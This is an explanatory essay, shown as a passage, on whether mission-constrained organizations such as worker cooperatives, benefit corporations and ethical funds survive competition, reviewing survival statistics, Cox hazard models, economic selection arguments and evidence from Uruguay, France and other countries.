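# Do mission-constrained organizations survive competition, and what does their record suggest about AI agents?

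## What is a mission-constrained organization, and how is its survival measured?

A mission-constrained organization is one that has bound itself to pass up some profitable actions, or to take some unprofitable ones, for a purpose other than profit. For example, Norway's large sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, owns no shares in tobacco producers. A rival investor without that rule can buy them, and earns more in years when tobacco shares do well. Other examples are a bank that may not charge interest and a factory whose workers will not sell control of it to outsiders. People have long disagreed about whether such organizations can survive alongside competitors that have made no such promise. Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, recalls that John Stuart Mill expected worker-run firms to become the dominant form of production, which they have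 not.

People who study AI now consult this record too, because AI systems have begun to buy, sell and negotiate on their own, and developers give some of them values that rule out profitable actions. These agents are too new to have a long record of competition, while worker-run firms and religious enterprises have competed for centuries.

### Constraint, goal and slogan

A mission constraint is a binding commitment that rules out some profitable actions or requires some unprofitable ones. The tobacco rule is a clear case, because anyone can read the list of the fund's holdings and a single purchase would break the rule. An added goal is looser. Managers must give weight to something besides profit, but they decide how much and in which decisions. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, for example, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests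 with those of the people the company affects and with a public benefit that the company names in its founding document. That wording puts no product, supplier or customer off limits. A slogan is weaker still, since no decision could breach it.

The outdoor clothing company Patagonia has elements of a slogan, a goal and a constraint. In 2018 it changed its stated purpose to "We're in business to save our home planet", which on its own is a slogan. The company's *Work in Progress Report* (2025) says the words are also part of its legal charter, which makes them at least a goal. Its practice of giving away 1% of sales each year comes closest to a constraint, because it gives the money in bad years as well as good ones.

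A mission can put a company at a competitive disadvantage only if it requires the company to give something up. A high survival rate among companies whose missions are only slogans would therefore not show whether companies can survive under real constraints.

### Four kinds of organization

A worker cooperative is a firm that its workers own and control, with one vote per member. Other cooperatives may belong to consumers or farmers, and the International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles* defines cooperatives in general by joint ownership and democratic control. Worker cooperatives are usually compared with conventional firms, where investors own the company, vote in proportion to their shares and have it run for their profit. The best-known worker cooperatives are those of Mondragon, a group in the Basque Country with sales of €11.3 billion and 71,400 people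 in 2025. According to Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025*, each cooperative puts at least 13% of its profit, which a conventional competitor would keep, into a shared fund that partly covers the losses of the others.

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal form requires its directors to weigh a public benefit alongside profit. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010. Patagonia is a California benefit corporation. It is also a Certified B Corp, a separate status for companies that have passed the private standard of the non-profit B Lab. Staples and Sharma (2026) complain in *Social Mission and Startup Survival* that writers often conflate the two, and this confusion causes problems in the evidence discussed below.

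An ethical fund is an investment fund that excludes or selects companies on moral, social, environmental or religious grounds. Norway's fund, the example here, has sold out of tobacco and some fossil fuel companies, mainly those with large revenues from coal, as GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* recounts. The fund's rules can change, so "binding" means binding until whoever has the authority decides otherwise. The government put interim ethical guidelines in place in November 2025, and in October 2026 a state commission proposed letting the fund invest in some companies with ties to nuclear weapons, which drew furious criticism, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026).

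A religious enterprise earns income under the rules of a religion. Islamic banks may not charge interest, so they earn income from shared profits or from a margin on goods they buy and resell. Monasteries are an older example. The Trappist monks of Westvleteren, in Belgium, brew beer to support their abbey and make much less than they could sell.

### Exit, hazard and the Cox model

Exit is the end of an organization as a separate entity, by dissolution, merger or conversion. To study it, researchers take organizations that started at about the same time and record what share remains at each age. That share, plotted against age, is the survival curve. Of the private-sector business establishments that opened in the United States in March 2013, 79.6% were still operating after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten, by the count of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. (An establishment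 is a single place of business, so a chain that shuts one shop adds to the losses.)

The hazard is the chance that an organization exits in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. It is measured as a share of the organizations still open, while the drop in the survival curve is a share of all those that started. The American figures imply a hazard of 20.4% in the first year. In the second year the share still open fell from 79.6% to 68.9%, a hazard of 13.4%, and by the tenth year the hazard was under 8%. Because young businesses are more likely to close, a fair comparison has to match firms by age.

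A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, estimated a ratio of 0.71 for worker cooperatives in Uruguay, meaning their hazard was 29% lower than that of conventional firms. If conventional firms exited at a constant 10% a year, about 35% would be left after ten years (0.9¹⁰). With a ratio of 0.71, cooperatives would exit at 7.1% a year, and about 48% would be left.

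| Years since founding | Left at 10% a year | Left at 7.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% |
| 5 | 59% | 69% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% |
| 20 | 12% | 23% |

The gap is hardly visible after one year, but after twenty the longer-lived group has nearly twice as many survivors. A ratio that looks modest can therefore matter a good deal over a generation, and a study of only two or three years may miss the effect.

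Raw hazards are still a poor comparison, because cooperatives may start larger than other firms, or cluster in services, or open in recessions. The usual remedy is a model that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1972. It has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁·COOP + β₂·X)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that may rise and fall with age in any way, COOP equals 1 for a cooperative and 0 otherwise, and X stands for the variables the researcher holds constant. In Burdín's study, X contains the firm's initial size and average wage, its industry and its year of entry. The hazard ratio is exp(β₁).

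The estimate is based on the order in which firms exit. Suppose two of ten otherwise similar firms of the same age are cooperatives. If cooperatives had the same hazard as the rest, the next firm to close would be a cooperative with probability 20%. With a hazard ratio of 0.71, the probability is 1.42/9.42, or about 15%. The researcher calculates this kind of probability for every exit in the data and picks the β that makes the observed sequence most likely. The baseline hazard cancels out, so the researcher doesn't need to know its shape. Firms still open when the data end are included in the comparisons up to that date, so they are neither ignored nor treated as closed.

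This method assumes that the ratio is the same at every age. Burdín's test did not reject that assumption for the cooperative variable alone but did reject it for the model as a whole, so he ran other models that do not need it. Cooperatives survived longer in those models too.

### How survival figures mislead

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group only by the members that remain. *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms*, a study of French producer cooperatives in the 1970s, found many of them still healthy after fifty years of operation. That finding alone doesn't give a survival rate, which requires knowing how many cooperatives started, including those that closed in the 1930s. With a 10% yearly exit rate, about five firms in a thousand would remain after fifty years, and those five may look healthy. To avoid this bias, Burdín excluded every firm already active when his records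 began in January 1997 and followed only those that entered later.

Selection bias is harder to remove. People who found a cooperative or a benefit corporation differ from other founders, and that difference may explain why their firms survive. *Well-being at work* (Fabre and Loose) gives a five-year survival rate of 76% for French worker cooperatives and 61% for all French companies. But when *Entry resources and the survival of worker‐owned firms* (Mirabel, 2025) matched French worker-owned firms with conventional ones that had similar capital, size and founders at the start, most of the advantage disappeared.

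Ownership may still have an effect. Mirabel also suggests that worker ownership may help a firm gather more resources at the start, in which case matching on starting capital removes part of that effect. Whether to match depends on whether the question is how a cooperative fares against a rival with the same starting capital or what happens to people who choose to found one.

Benveniste avoids some of this by comparing employee buyouts of conventional Italian firms with similar firms that restructured in the same year under conventional owners. The design deals better with the choice of legal form, but it covers only firms that workers thought worth taking over.

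The same bias affects certified B Corps in a simpler form. Certification costs money and requires outside verification, so stronger and older companies are more likely to obtain it. Staples and Sharma therefore warn against applying B Corps' results to new benefit corporations. In their own Californian data, established companies that converted to benefit corporation status lasted much longer than start-ups of either kind. This is expected, because a company has to survive its risky early years before it can convert.

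Tax privileges can be mistaken for organizational strength. Uruguayan cooperatives pay no employer payroll tax on their members' wages, and Italian ones can shelter up to 70% of profits from tax. When Burdín controlled for the payroll tax rate each firm actually faced, the Uruguayan cooperatives' advantage shrank to 29%.

Mergers also complicate the measurement, because a profitable company that a competitor buys disappears from the register just as a bankrupt one does. Burdín's records do not separate the two, though he thinks mergers are a negligible share of the exits. If they are not, the error probably overstates cooperatives' relative survival, because an outsider can buy a conventional firm's shares far more easily than a cooperative's memberships. Staples and Sharma instead removed firms that had merged or converted. This avoids counting successful firms as failures, but it also discards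 cases in which a company may have ended its mission by selling itself.

The samples are also small. Staples and Sharma followed start-ups from 2012 and 2013 until 2025 and found 18 of 99 benefit corporations still active, against 34 of 138 conventional corporations. The difference is 6.5 percentage points in favor of the conventional firms, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9 points in their favor to 4 points against. They conclude that a social mission does not materially affect survival. That conclusion is too strong, because the data are compatible with no effect but also with benefit corporations surviving at well under half the conventional rate. Burdín's data cover 29,125 firms, but only 223 of them are cooperatives and only 90 of those closed. The small number of cooperative closures limits the precision of the comparison, however many other firms it includes.

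### Three outcomes, and market share

Most of these studies record only whether an organization still exists. But a mission-constrained organization can exit, survive with its mission, or survive without it, and an ordinary survival curve doesn't distinguish the last two outcomes. Mission drift is the gradual or sudden loss of the mission by an organization that continues to exist. A cooperative can drift by hiring more and more workers who never become members. Burdín classed a firm as worker-managed only if hired employees came to no more than 20% of members when it started, but he still counted a firm that later passed that limit as a survivor. As a check, he removed the cooperatives whose lifetime average was above 20%, and the result held.

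Counting only the organizations that kept their mission could easily reverse a conclusion about survival. In the worked example, 48% of cooperatives and 35% of conventional firms were still in business after ten years. If a third of those remaining cooperatives had given up the mission by then, only 32% of the original cooperatives would have survived with it, a lower rate than for conventional firms.

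Survival is also a weak sign of a firm's health. In the Californian study, a firm counts as surviving if the state lists it as legally active, whether or not it is doing any business.

Survival is also a poor guide to market share, which depends on how many organizations start and how fast they grow as well as on how many exit. Suppose founders set up one cooperative for every hundred conventional firms, and the exit rates are 7.1% and 10% as before. In the long run there will be about 1.4 cooperatives for every hundred conventional firms. Uruguay's cooperatives are in roughly this situation. They close less often than conventional firms but make up only about 1% of the firms in Burdín's data.

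## Does competition eliminate organizations that refuse profitable options?

According to a well-known argument in economics, Uruguay's cooperatives should close more often than conventional firms, not less often. A firm that turns down profitable options earns less than a rival that takes them. The rival can use the extra profit to cut prices or expand, so the first firm should eventually shrink and close. The argument has a weak and a strong version, and only the strong one implies that a firm can't give up profit for a mission and survive.

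### The selection argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the first, weaker version of the argument that competition eliminates organizations that refuse profitable options. He explained how economists can predict what firms do even when managers cannot know which action will pay best. Profitable firms stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He compared this to thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. After a while the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer may mistake them for good planners.

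Alchian argued that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, but that this profit may be far below the largest possible one. He compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. A firm that refuses some profitable options can therefore survive if its rivals are badly run or slow to notice those options.

He also argued that luck plays a large part in survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped once its two players were even again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, an abbey brewery that has lasted for centuries may owe its survival to its rules or to luck.

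Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay on economic method that a firm prospers and expands when its behavior happens to match what a well-informed profit maximizer would do, even if habit or chance produced that behavior. Other firms, he argued, lose resources and survive only with outside money. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces a similar claim to Stephen Enke, who wrote in 1951 that active competition eventually leaves only firms that have optimized almost completely and earn just enough to survive. In such a market, a constraint that costs 1% of revenue would put a firm out of business unless something offsets it.

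Gary Becker applied the same reasoning to prejudice in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Suppose that men cost 100 a day and equally productive women cost 90. An employer who dislikes employing women acts as if their wage were, say, 20% higher, or 108, so he hires men. A rival without the prejudice hires women at 90. If wages are 40% of the first employer's revenue, the rival saves 4% of that revenue, which should be enough to drive the first employer out of a competitive market. The prejudice would stop costing him money only if unprejudiced employers hired so many women that women's wages rose to 100.

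Competition puts an employer who refuses a profitable option at the same kind of disadvantage whether the reason is bad, as with Becker's discriminating employer, or good, as with a factory owner who will not employ children.

### Why selection may not reach the maximizers

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, described the demanding conditions that would have to hold for selection to leave only profit maximizers. Some firm has to be maximizing profit already, because selection works only on policies that firms try. Firms also have to stick to their policies, since a firm that finds the best one by accident and drops it a year later gains no lasting advantage. And the more profitable firms have to use their profits to grow.

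The ranking of policies by profit must also stay the same as market conditions change, and Winter and Richard Nelson doubted in a later book that it does. For instance, a bank that refuses risky loans earns less than its rivals in a boom but may outlast them in a crash.

Maximizing profit can even shorten a firm's life. Blume and Easley's survey describes a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners divide earnings between dividends and cash kept in the firm. The policy that maximizes the value of the owners' dividends caps the cash they keep in the firm, so a long enough run of bad years will bankrupt it. Owners who kept more in the firm would get less from it, but it would last longer. An organization whose rules forbid it to pay out its reserves follows something like this second policy.

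Markets with only a few firms are another exception. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* showed that a firm can give up some profit and still outlast its rivals if its behavior hurts them more. Suppose two firms each earn a profit per unit of 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells 4, each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing only its own sales. If one firm raises its sales to 6, the profit per unit falls to 2, so its own profit drops to 12 but its rival's drops further, to 8. This effect helps a firm whose mission leads it to produce more than would maximize its profit, for example to protect jobs, but does little for one whose mission forbids some sales.

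Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modeled the process with firms that can grow only out of their own earnings. Their result partly supports Friedman. If two owners are equally patient and one maximizes profit while the other earns a consistently lower return, the first drives out the second. But survival depends on the owner's patience combined with the rate of return, and what owners like to consume makes no difference. Suppose a constrained firm earns 8% a year and its owner leaves 97% of the funds in the business, while a conventional rival earns 10% and its owner leaves in 94%. The constrained firm grows by 4.8% a year (0.97 × 1.08) and the rival by 3.4% (0.94 × 1.10). If they start at the same size and those returns hold, the constrained firm is nearly twice as large after fifty years.

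A mission still costs the owner money, since refusing profitable options lowers the rate of return and the owner has to take less out to make up for it. Selection can also be slow. If two firms started at the same size, their owners left in the same share, and the returns were 9% and 10%, the constrained firm would still be 63% as large as its rival after fifty years.

Blume and Easley studied investors as well as firms. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they proved that when people can trade on every possible outcome, their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who keeps any wealth in the long run, and their attitude to risk does not matter.

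Beliefs affect which investors keep their wealth. Suppose two equally patient investors start with the same wealth and bet against each other on a fair coin. One thinks heads has a 50% chance and the other 60%, and each splits their money between heads and tails in proportion to the odds they believe. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, the second has 13% as much as the first. By this logic, an owner who knows that a mission is costly and saves more to cover it has better prospects than one who wrongly expects it to be profitable. But where some trades are impossible, investors with mistaken beliefs may get richer and keep unprofitable firms alive by funding them.

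### Shleifer's pessimism and Frank's reply

These models mostly concern whether a firm with a fixed policy will survive. In Shleifer's (2004) *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the owner can change the policy. He values ethical conduct and will pay for it, but spends less on it when his income falls. Suppose one shoe factory starts to employ children. Its costs fall, the market price of shoes follows, and the income of an owner who employs only adults falls too. Even if nobody has become greedier, that owner either closes or, if there is still some profit to protect, starts employing children too.

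Shleifer applied the idea to child labor, bribery, executive pay, misleading accounts and the commercial activities of universities. Bribery shows most clearly that his argument applies only to constraints that raise costs or lose revenue. A bribe that gets goods through customs for less than the tariff lowers a firm's costs, so its competitors have to pay bribes too. A bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to raises its costs, so competition gives other firms no reason to copy it. Such bribes are common anyway, and Shleifer suggests this is because officials who have bought their posts need to recover the money.

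Shleifer did not expect customers to reward ethical firms in the short run, because most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. Persuasion works better on companies with rents, meaning profits above what they need to stay in business. Protesters can put more pressure on Nike, which earns rents from its name, than on an anonymous subcontractor. Shleifer was optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, but that does little for a firm that has to meet its payroll this year.

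In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) dispute the general claim. They find that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of profitable suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences. But they also find that it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and of non-profits, which are the cases closest to a mission-constrained organization. The paper is therefore a weaker rebuttal for such organizations than it first appears.

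The economist Robert Frank gave a different answer in *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?* (1996). He argued that a responsible firm can have higher costs and still compete because it is better at solving commitment problems, which arise when two parties would both gain from a deal but one could cheat later and the other knows it. For example, a customer cannot check the quality of a roof until it rains, so a roofer with a reputation for never cutting corners may get the job even at a higher price.

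Frank saw this advantage in dealings with customers, employees and other firms. He added that many people prefer to deal with responsible firms, even when they know their own purchase is too small to change anything.

In the later *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*, Frank argues that a firm can gain from its principles, mainly because people want to work for it. He compares such a firm to an honest person. He asks readers to imagine losing an envelope with their address on it and $10,000 in cash inside. Most people can name a friend who would certainly return it, although they have never seen that friend tested. If people can judge character this well, an honest person is valuable in any job that requires trust, despite passing up chances to steal.

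The argument is weakest when it moves from friends to companies, because people know their friends for years but know most companies from advertisements, which any company can buy.

Some evidence supports the effect on employees. *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* reports that firms that match their employees' gifts to charity have higher labor productivity and are more likely to appear on a list of the 100 best companies to work for. But matching gifts is a much lighter commitment than refusing to employ children, so the finding is only weak evidence of how large a cost such gains can cover.

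Shleifer and Frank disagree mostly about how many customers and workers care how firms behave, and whether they can tell which firms deserve their support. Comparing industries will not easily settle this. Flammer (2015) points out that managers who take a long view may be more inclined to spend on social responsibility and may also choose industries with little competition. Established companies may also spend more on social responsibility to keep new rivals out.

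### Who pays for a constraint

In his essay on the social responsibility of business, Friedman objected that an executive who pursues a social purpose is spending other people's money. The money comes from stockholders if profits fall, customers if prices rise, or employees if wages fall. He meant this as a moral complaint, but these are also the only people who can keep a constrained firm going. In a competitive market they have to be willing, because each of them can go to a rival instead.

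In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Besley and Ghatak explain that an organization has less need of strong pay incentives when its workers share its mission. A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a project is worth 100 to the employer if it succeeds, and the worker chooses how hard to try. The effort needed to succeed with probability p has a cost to the worker of 100 × p²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker receives a bonus b and also values the success itself at θ.

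- The worker's best choice is p = (b + θ)/100.
- The employer's expected gain is p × (100 − b), which is largest at b = (100 − θ)/2.
- With θ = 0, the bonus is 50, the project succeeds half the time, and the employer gains 25.
- With θ = 20, the bonus is 40, the project succeeds 60% of the time, and the employer gains 36.

An employer whose workers share its mission pays a smaller bonus and gets more effort. Besley and Ghatak also warn that a workforce chosen for its attachment to a mission may resist innovation. An organization can therefore gain from such workers for years and then lose its advantage when the technology changes.

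Suppose a constraint costs a firm 3% of revenue. Competition leaves its conventional rivals a profit of 0.5% of revenue, and the constrained firm's owners are willing to earn no profit. Wages are 40% of revenue, and workers who value the mission accept 4% less pay, which saves 1.6% of revenue. Customers pay 1% more.

| | Share of revenue | Profit after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a conventional rival | +0.5% | 0.5% |
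| Cost of the constraint | −3.0% | −2.5% |
| Workers accept 4% less pay | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| Customers pay 1% more | +1.0% | +0.1% |

The firm survives with a profit of 0.1% of revenue. If customers cannot verify the mission, they have no reason to pay extra for it, and the firm loses 0.9% of revenue a year. It would be worse if customers kept paying extra but could not tell an honest firm from an impostor. An impostor that collects the extra 1% without bearing the mission's cost makes a profit of 1.5% of revenue, which it can use to undercut the honest firm.

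Farmers who sell ordinary fruit in bulk are close to the first case. A McGraw Hill textbook quotes a peach grower who says, "I can't farm very long just on social consciousness." He expects buyers to keep choosing peaches mainly by price until they value his principles more.

The result depends just as much on how much extra customers pay and on wages' share of revenue. Without the extra 1% from customers, workers would have to accept 6.25% less pay for the firm to break even. If wages were only 10% of revenue, the same 4% pay cut would save 0.4% of revenue, and the firm would lose 1.1% of revenue a year even with customers who pay extra. A mission is therefore harder to sustain in a refinery, where wages are a small share of revenue, than in a school, where they are a large share.

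In a market where rivals earn a profit of 5% of revenue, on the other hand, the owners could bear the whole 3% themselves and still make a profit. The mission would last as long as the owners accepted the lower profit, but they could later drop it or sell the company.

A loss-making firm can also survive for years. If it loses 0.9% of revenue a year and starts with reserves of 9% of revenue, it can last ten years. Researchers who followed it for only five years would count it as a success.

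### A test of Becker's prediction

Prejudice against hiring women is a convenient test of the selection argument, because an employer can hardly advertise it as a mission and so has few ways to recover its cost. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2009) studied Austrian start-ups, using a large data set that links firms to their employees over time. Because prejudice can't be observed directly, they compared the share of women in each firm with the industry average and took a very low share as a sign of strong prejudice. They then looked at how long the firms lasted.

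Firms that started with very few women for their industry closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, a substantial difference for young firms. Firms with the most women lasted no longer than typical ones. This pattern fits Becker's idea that strong prejudice is what costs money better than it fits the idea that women are cheaper to employ and every additional woman helps a firm survive.

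Some strongly discriminating firms survived, and they hired more women over time. The owners in Shleifer's examples also change their behavior under competition, but they give up a scruple rather than a prejudice.

The study's obvious weakness is that a low share of women may go along with something else that shortens a firm's life, such as poor management or a founder who recruits from a narrow circle of acquaintances. Such firms close an estimated 18 months sooner, but only part of that gap can be attributed to prejudice. The result still supports the weak version of the selection argument better than the strong one, because firms with a low share of women closed sooner but not at once, and some adapted.

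### When a constrained organization should survive

These arguments imply that a constrained organization will last if its workers, customers and owners willingly cover the cost of its constraints, or if its rivals bear the same cost. Each condition should be detectable in the records of real organizations.

| Condition | What the records should show if it matters |
|---|---|
| Workers value the mission, and wages are a large part of costs | Lower pay or fewer resignations for similar work, and longer lives in labor-intensive industries |
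| Customers care about the mission and can verify it | Higher prices or more loyal customers, and little benefit where imitation is easy |
| Owners accept a lower return and leave money in the organization | Larger reserves, and trouble when control passes to investors who want higher payouts |
| Profits in the market are high enough to absorb the cost | Longer lives behind a strong brand or a protected position, and closures or abandoned missions when competition increases |
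| The law or custom binds rivals too | Little difference in survival where everyone obeys the rule, and a growing one where enforcement is weak |

Outside money, from a donor or a parent church for example, can stand in for any of these.

If none of the conditions holds, an organization should either close early or continue without its mission. The theory does not predict which will be more common. That depends on who controls the organization when money runs short and how easily they can change its rules.

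## Do worker cooperatives fail more often than conventional firms, and why are they rare?

In a worker cooperative, the workers hold the votes, so the firm can't raise money by selling control to investors. Several economic theories predict that this will make it fail sooner. Most of the evidence contradicts them, yet worker cooperatives are rare almost everywhere. They make up about 0.6% of firms with employees in Italy, 0.1% in France and less than 0.01% in the United States, according to Mirabel's *Performance and Rarity of Worker-Owned Firms* (2022).

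### Why economists expected failure

In 1976 the economist Eirik Furubotn described what is now called the horizon problem. In many cooperatives the members own the firm collectively, so they share its profits while they work there and have no claim on them after they leave. Suppose such a cooperative can buy a machine for 100 that will earn 15 a year for ten years, and the interest rate is 5%. Those earnings are worth 116 today, so an investor who owned the firm would buy the machine, even just before retiring, because the price of the firm would include the machine's future earnings. A member who will retire in five years gets a share of only the first five years' earnings, worth 65, and will vote to pay the money out instead. That member would vote for the machine only if it earned at least 23 a year. If this reasoning is right, a cooperative with many older members will invest too little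 and fall behind its rivals.

Shares that departing members could sell at full value would solve the horizon problem, but few cooperatives have them, partly because a departing member might sell to someone who would make a poor colleague. Burdín cites a survey in which fewer than 10% of Uruguay's worker cooperatives had individual shares, so if the horizon problem is serious, most cooperatives there should suffer from it.

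Cooperatives also find it harder to raise capital. A bank may worry that the members will vote themselves high wages or wear out the equipment before the loan is repaid. Workers seldom have much property to pledge as collateral, and those who put their savings into the firm can lose both their savings and their jobs if it fails.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that workers also have more trouble making decisions together, because they may disagree about pay, effort and job security, while investors can usually agree on wanting more profit. Members also tend to vote for fairly equal pay, so the most skilled, whom the cooperative most needs, can often earn more by leaving.

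An older theory, which Benjamin Ward published in 1958, predicted that a cooperative would shrink when its customers wanted more. Ward assumed that members want the highest possible income per head. Take a workshop that pays a fixed rent of 200 a day. With 9 members it sells 300 worth of goods a day and with 16 it sells 400, so each member earns 11.11 in the smaller workshop and 12.50 in the larger. If higher demand raises prices by a third, each earns 22.22 in the smaller workshop and 20.83 in the larger, so the members would do better with fewer colleagues. Researchers have not found cooperatives behaving this way. One likely reason is that no member wants to vote for expulsions when everyone has the same chance of being expelled.

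### Uruguay's cooperatives and their rivals

Burdín tested the expectation that cooperatives fail more often, using monthly social security records of firms in 112 Uruguayan industries from January 1997 to July 2009. Of the 29,125 firms that opened in that period, 223 were worker-managed. By the end, 40.4% of these had closed, against 53% of the conventional firms. The records covered cooperatives for 46 months on average and conventional firms for 43, so the gap is not explained by cooperatives being younger. After he adjusted for starting size, starting wage, industry and year of entry, the rate at which surviving firms closed was 25% lower for cooperatives than for conventional firms.

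Starting size could still distort this comparison. Uruguayan law requires a cooperative to have at least six members, while 84% of the conventional firms started with fewer than six workers, and very small firms close more often. Excluding every firm that started with fewer than six workers increased the cooperatives' advantage to 40%. If cooperatives lasted longer only because they started larger, the advantage should have shrunk.

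Taxes explain part of the cooperatives' lower closure rate. Cooperative members' wages are exempt from a payroll tax that was 12.5% for most of the period. Conventional firms in some industries were also fully or partly exempt, so the tax averaged 8.1% of the wage bill in conventional firms and 1.3% in cooperatives. Each extra percentage point of tax raised the hazard of closure by about 3%. Controlling for the tax reduced the cooperatives' advantage from a 40% lower hazard to a 29% lower one, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 49% for the 29% estimate. The data are good evidence that cooperatives did not close more often than similar conventional firms, but only weak evidence of how much less often they closed.

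The advantage came from services, where cooperatives' hazard was 46% lower. He found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport, but the manufacturing estimate is imprecise, and the cooperatives' hazard there could have been anywhere from 18% lower to 73% higher. He attributes the contrast to services' modest need for equipment, which fits the theory that cooperatives have trouble raising capital. The contrast also fits the earlier prediction that a constraint is easier to bear where wages are a large part of costs.

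But tax rules may be part of the explanation. For about six years from 2001, the government exempted conventional manufacturers and much of the transport sector from payroll tax. Conventional firms in these two sectors therefore had the same exemption as cooperatives for about half the period, and the cooperatives there showed no advantage. The estimates for separate sectors do not control for tax, so some of the 46% difference in services may be due to tax. Tax is unlikely to explain all of it, because schools, which are also services, were exempt throughout.

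The 20% limit on hired employees in Burdín's definition of a worker-managed firm comes from Uruguayan law. A cooperative that exceeds it loses its tax exemption, though it can hire more people for seasonal work. Of the 304 registered cooperatives, 223 met the limit when they opened. Leaving out those that averaged above it over their whole lives barely changed the result. Among firms with at least six workers, and before the tax adjustment, the hazard was 38% lower instead of 40%. Including all 304 didn't change the result either.

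Cooperatives might also last longer because their members lack other jobs. An investor can close a failing business and put the money elsewhere, while members who would be unemployed may accept very low pay to keep it open. If this explains why cooperatives last longer, their advantage should be larger in a recession. Uruguay's economy shrank by 3.7% a year from 1999 to 2002 and grew by 5.8% a year from 2004 to 2007. Cooperatives survived longer than conventional firms in both periods, and the difference was slightly larger in the boom, when members could more easily find other jobs.

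Steady employment seems to matter more. Cooperatives changed their number of workers less from year to year than conventional firms, and their pay more. When Burdín added employment variability to the model, about a third of the cooperatives' survival advantage disappeared. A firm in trouble lays people off before it closes, so unstable employment could be a symptom of approaching failure. To reduce this problem, he measured variability before 2004 and survival afterward, and got a similar result. People who expect to keep their jobs may be more willing to learn skills that are useful only in that firm, or to tell managers how to do the work with fewer people.

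All of this evidence comes from firms whose founders chose whether to form a cooperative. Burdín acknowledges that cooperatives may attract unusually motivated workers or open in industries that suit them. Selection could also make cooperatives look worse, because people start more of them in recessions, and founders who start a business for fear of unemployment tend to do worse. He mentions laboratory experiments that randomly assigned people to democratic or conventional teams and found that democracy improved incentives. Those results are causal, but such short experiments are poor evidence of whether a firm will last ten years.

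### Other countries

Other research supports the Uruguayan result. In *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, Olsen (2013) collected survival studies from five countries and compared them with American data on conventional firms, half of which close within about four years.

| Worker cooperatives | Years until half had closed | Same figure for local conventional firms |
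|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, founded 1997–2009 | 7 | 5 |
| Britain, founded 1975–81 | At least 5 | 4 |
| Britain, founded 1982–83 | 3 | 4 |
| Israel, founded 1924–92 | 4 | Not reported |
| Canada | More than 17 | Not reported |

The only comparison Olsen found for France covers firms' first three years. Three-quarters of the cooperatives founded in 1987 survived that long, against fewer than 60% of conventional firms. He concludes that cooperatives live at least as long as conventional firms. The table mostly supports him, but it is far weaker evidence that they live much longer. The studies define cooperatives differently, and the Canadian and Israeli ones don't compare them with local conventional firms. Only a quarter of the Israeli cooperatives lasted ten years, while a quarter of American business establishments lasted seventeen. But the Israeli cooperatives employed many non-members, and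 the count of their failures may include cooperatives that turned into ordinary firms.

Cooperatives are most likely to close in their second or third year, while American businesses are most likely to close in their first. Members' early enthusiasm may keep a cooperative open through a first year in which a lone owner would give up. A study that stopped after one or two years could therefore overstate how well cooperatives survive.

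American worker cooperatives may not fail unusually often, although few remain. Olsen estimates that people have founded about 2,000 since the 1790s, and a 2009 census found only 223. Most of the 2,000 date from the late 1970s, and by one estimate 750 to 1,000 were operating in 1980. If none had opened since, 22% to 30% of those would have lasted almost three decades. The real figure must be lower because some of the 223 opened later. The census also used a stricter definition. Only 24% of American establishments that opened in 1994 survived eighteen years, so a survival rate somewhat below 22% after three decades would not be unusual.

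Mirabel compared cooperatives with conventional firms in six cohorts of new French firms. He calculated from each firm's starting characteristics how likely it was to be a cooperative, then paired firms with nearly the same likelihood. Most of the cooperatives' survival advantage disappeared in this comparison, but they still lasted significantly longer in industries that need little capital or specialized knowledge, another sign that they do well where capital needs are low.

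His doctoral thesis had reached nearly the opposite conclusion by a similar method. In it, cooperatives' risk of closing was 34% lower than conventional firms' before matching and 50% lower after, as Mirabel wrote in 2022. Matching can only remove differences that a researcher has measured, and the result can depend heavily on which characteristics and pairs the researcher chooses. In both analyses, French cooperatives close no sooner than similar conventional firms, but how much longer their form makes them last is unsettled.

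### When workers buy an existing firm

Some cooperatives begin as conventional firms that their employees buy. *Survival advantage of worker buyouts over newly created worker-owned firms* (Mirabel, 2021) compared French buyouts with newly created cooperatives. The hazard of failure was 32% lower when workers bought a healthy company, 18% lower when they bought one in difficulty, and 64% lower when a cooperative took over a non-profit organization.

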